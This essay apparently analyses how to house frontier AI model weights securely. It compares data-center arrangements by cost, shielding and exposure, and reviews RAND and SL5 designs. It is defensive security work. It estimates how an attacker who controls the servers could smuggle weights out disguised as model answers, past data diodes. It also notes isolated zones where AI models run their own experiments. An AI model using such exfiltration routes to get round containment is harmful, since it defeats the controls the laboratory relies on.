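Distance from users is often a minor problem. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a site 1,500 kilometres away adds about 15 milliseconds to each round trip. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer won't notice. The delay matters more for robots and other systems that need many quick responses in a row.

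The loss of flexibility is more serious. Leases in Phoenix now run for about seven years on average, and a building lasts much longer. A laboratory that rents GPUs can switch to a newer type or a different city when its contract ends, but one that builds for 120 kW racks may want much denser ones within a few years. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) gives a range of 30 to 250 kW for today's AI racks.

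A dedicated building is also easier to find than a shared one, where outsiders may not know which hall holds the laboratory's machines, or whether the laboratory is there at all. Help Net Security describes a study by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory that estimates the power, water and floor space of eleven frontier AI data centers.

Anonymity also protects against physical attack. In March 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. A 10 MW building would attract less attention than a giant campus, but a fence and a hundred metres of empty ground around it might make people curious.

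### The four arrangements compared

For the comparison below, the protected suite is a shielded room of 12 by 20 metres with 3 metres of clear floor on every side, so it takes up nearly twice the area of the cage. The room would be demanding to build because its power filters would have to carry about 13,900 amps per phase, more than eight times as much as those of the ten-rack room described earlier. The shielding cost is MIRI's estimate for materials, extended to 80 racks, and excludes labour, large filters and inspections.

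Entries marked "est." are estimates based on the example building or on market averages. The others describe what each arrangement normally involves.

| | Cage | Protected suite | Private hall | Dedicated building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest stranger's equipment | 1.2 m, across the aisle (est.) | 4.2 m, across the clear floor and the aisle (est.) | 5 m, upstairs (est.) | From 9 m on a campus to 100 m on owned land (est.) |
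| Control above and below | None beyond the cage | Shielded floor and ceiling, but the upstairs tenant remains | None beyond the hall, unless the laboratory rents the next floor | The whole building, though a landlord may keep the roof |
| Power path | Shared UPS and possibly busway | Shared UPS, with filters at the shield | Own UPS if negotiated; shared main switchgear | Own switchgear; a campus may share a substation |
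| Cable path | Shared trays, riser and meet-me room | Fibre through the shield, then the same shared route | Locked riser section if negotiated; shared meet-me room | Own ducts to the property line, or the landlord's ducts on a campus |
| Staff access | Landlord's staff inside; neighbours at the mesh | Escorted staff inside; neighbours at the mesh | Landlord's staff in the plant rooms and sometimes the hall | Landlord, GPU cloud and utility, depending on ownership |
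| Time | Weeks to months; over six months if the hall needs liquid cooling (est.) | 6 to 12 months once space is available (est.) | About a year or more (est.) | 2.5 years for build-to-suit; over 4 with a slow grid connection (est.) |
| Cost | $19–22 million a year (est.) | The same rent, plus extra floor and $0.35–1.5 million in shielding materials (est.) | $19–27 million a year (est.) | $113–160 million to build, without land or GPUs (est.) |
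| Remaining exposure | Every type of signal | Failed seals, open doors and slow changes in load | Radio signals to the next floor; pipes and cables; load | Load, lines that leave the site, staff and a known address |

At 10 MW, renting a cage instead of a private hall saves the laboratory little or no rent, because the laboratory pays for the same power either way. A private hall is clearly better than a cage if one is available. The choice between a hall and a protected suite is closer. The suite blocks radio waves better, but the hall keeps neighbours out of the aisle and has no seals that can fail unnoticed. A laboratory could combine the two by putting a few shielded racks for its keys in a private hall.

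Few landlords would give a private hall to a laboratory that needs only 300 kW. A dedicated building would make sense for a laboratory of that size only if its work were exceptionally sensitive.

### Splitting the work between sites

A laboratory could keep its weights and keys in a dedicated building and use shared halls for work that involves neither, such as preparing public data, running its website, testing software on models that anyone can download, and storing encrypted backups whose keys are elsewhere. A neighbour who picked up leakage from the equipment in the shared halls would then learn much less.

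This is consistent with RAND (2024), which urged laboratories to keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems and considered this achievable within a year. A laboratory with fewer copies also needs fewer protected buildings.

The SL5 draft divides the work in a similar way. Training, fine-tuning, inference and research on a model's internals take place in Weight Enclaves, each of which must be in a single facility. Experiments that AI models run for themselves are treated as less sensitive and take place outside the enclaves, in Red Zones, but these are still on an isolated network, and a shared hall with a mesh cage would not qualify as either kind of space.

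Keeping each enclave in one building makes very large training runs difficult. If a run needs more than one building, the sites have to exchange large amounts of data, and the draft's limit on outgoing traffic would force them to ship much of it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, training in which the sites synchronise once a day by drive. An update for a model with a trillion weights would fit on a single drive, but today's methods usually synchronise far more often.

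### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's 2026 design for sites that only run finished models divides the computer system into strictly separate parts and connects them through data diodes, devices that physically limit data to one direction. It relies on formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components meet their specifications. RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

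Comer and Young explain the choices behind a similar design in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They began with the losses a site had to prevent, then removed every process and feature it could do without. The resulting design can tolerate delays and interruptions, runs fixed software without ordinary networking, limits what people can bring in, and has very few staff on site. They conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has limited potential.

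Several of these choices would also reduce leakage. Shielded doors stay closed longer when there are fewer visitors, and fewer deliveries make it harder to bring in a hidden sensor. A site that can tolerate interruptions can switch off before a technician opens a rack. It can also be built on cheaper land far from cities.

However, fixed software gives an eavesdropper longer to record the same signals. Data diodes don't prevent this, because emanations bypass the network. A site with fixed software therefore needs distance and shielding even more than one that changes its software every week.

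### Inference needs the weights too

One objection to splitting the work is that a model needs its weights to answer questions. If a laboratory trains a model in a dedicated building and then runs it in nine shared halls, a thief can try to steal the weights from any of the halls. In a blog post in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 makes the same point about chips and data centers, arguing that weights are no safer than the least secure place that runs them.

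Confidential inference would make a shared hall much safer against an intruder on the network, but it wouldn't stop emanations from the chip. Anthropic describes it as a way to process encrypted data so that only servers verified as trustworthy can read it, and as one part of its effort to protect model weights. Irregular, a security company that worked with Anthropic on the design, notes that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need Security Level 4 or 5.

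The laboratory could also run a smaller model in shared space and keep its most capable one in the dedicated building. A theft from the shared hall would then expose only the smaller model. This works if customers are satisfied with the smaller model, but many laboratories make much of their money by selling access to their best model.

A third possibility is to send every request to the dedicated site, which could serve a substantial business on its own. If each GPU produced 2,000 tokens per second, the 5,760 GPUs in 80 racks could produce about 11.5 million tokens per second, enough for about 230,000 people at once at 50 tokens per second each. A very large model would probably be slower.

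But sending so many answers requires a wide connection to the outside, which weakens another defence. At 17 bits per token, the site would send out about 196 megabits of text per second. If an attacker took control of the servers and disguised the weights as answers, a trillion one-byte weights could leave in about 11 hours. A data diode wouldn't prevent this, because the data would travel in the permitted direction. RAND's narrow connections suit a site with few users, such as a government agency, much better than a public service.

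The case for splitting is therefore strongest for models that a laboratory uses only internally. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable future models to earn more by doing AI research inside the laboratory than by serving customers. Such a model has few users, who can wait a little longer for answers, and it never needs to run in a shared hall.
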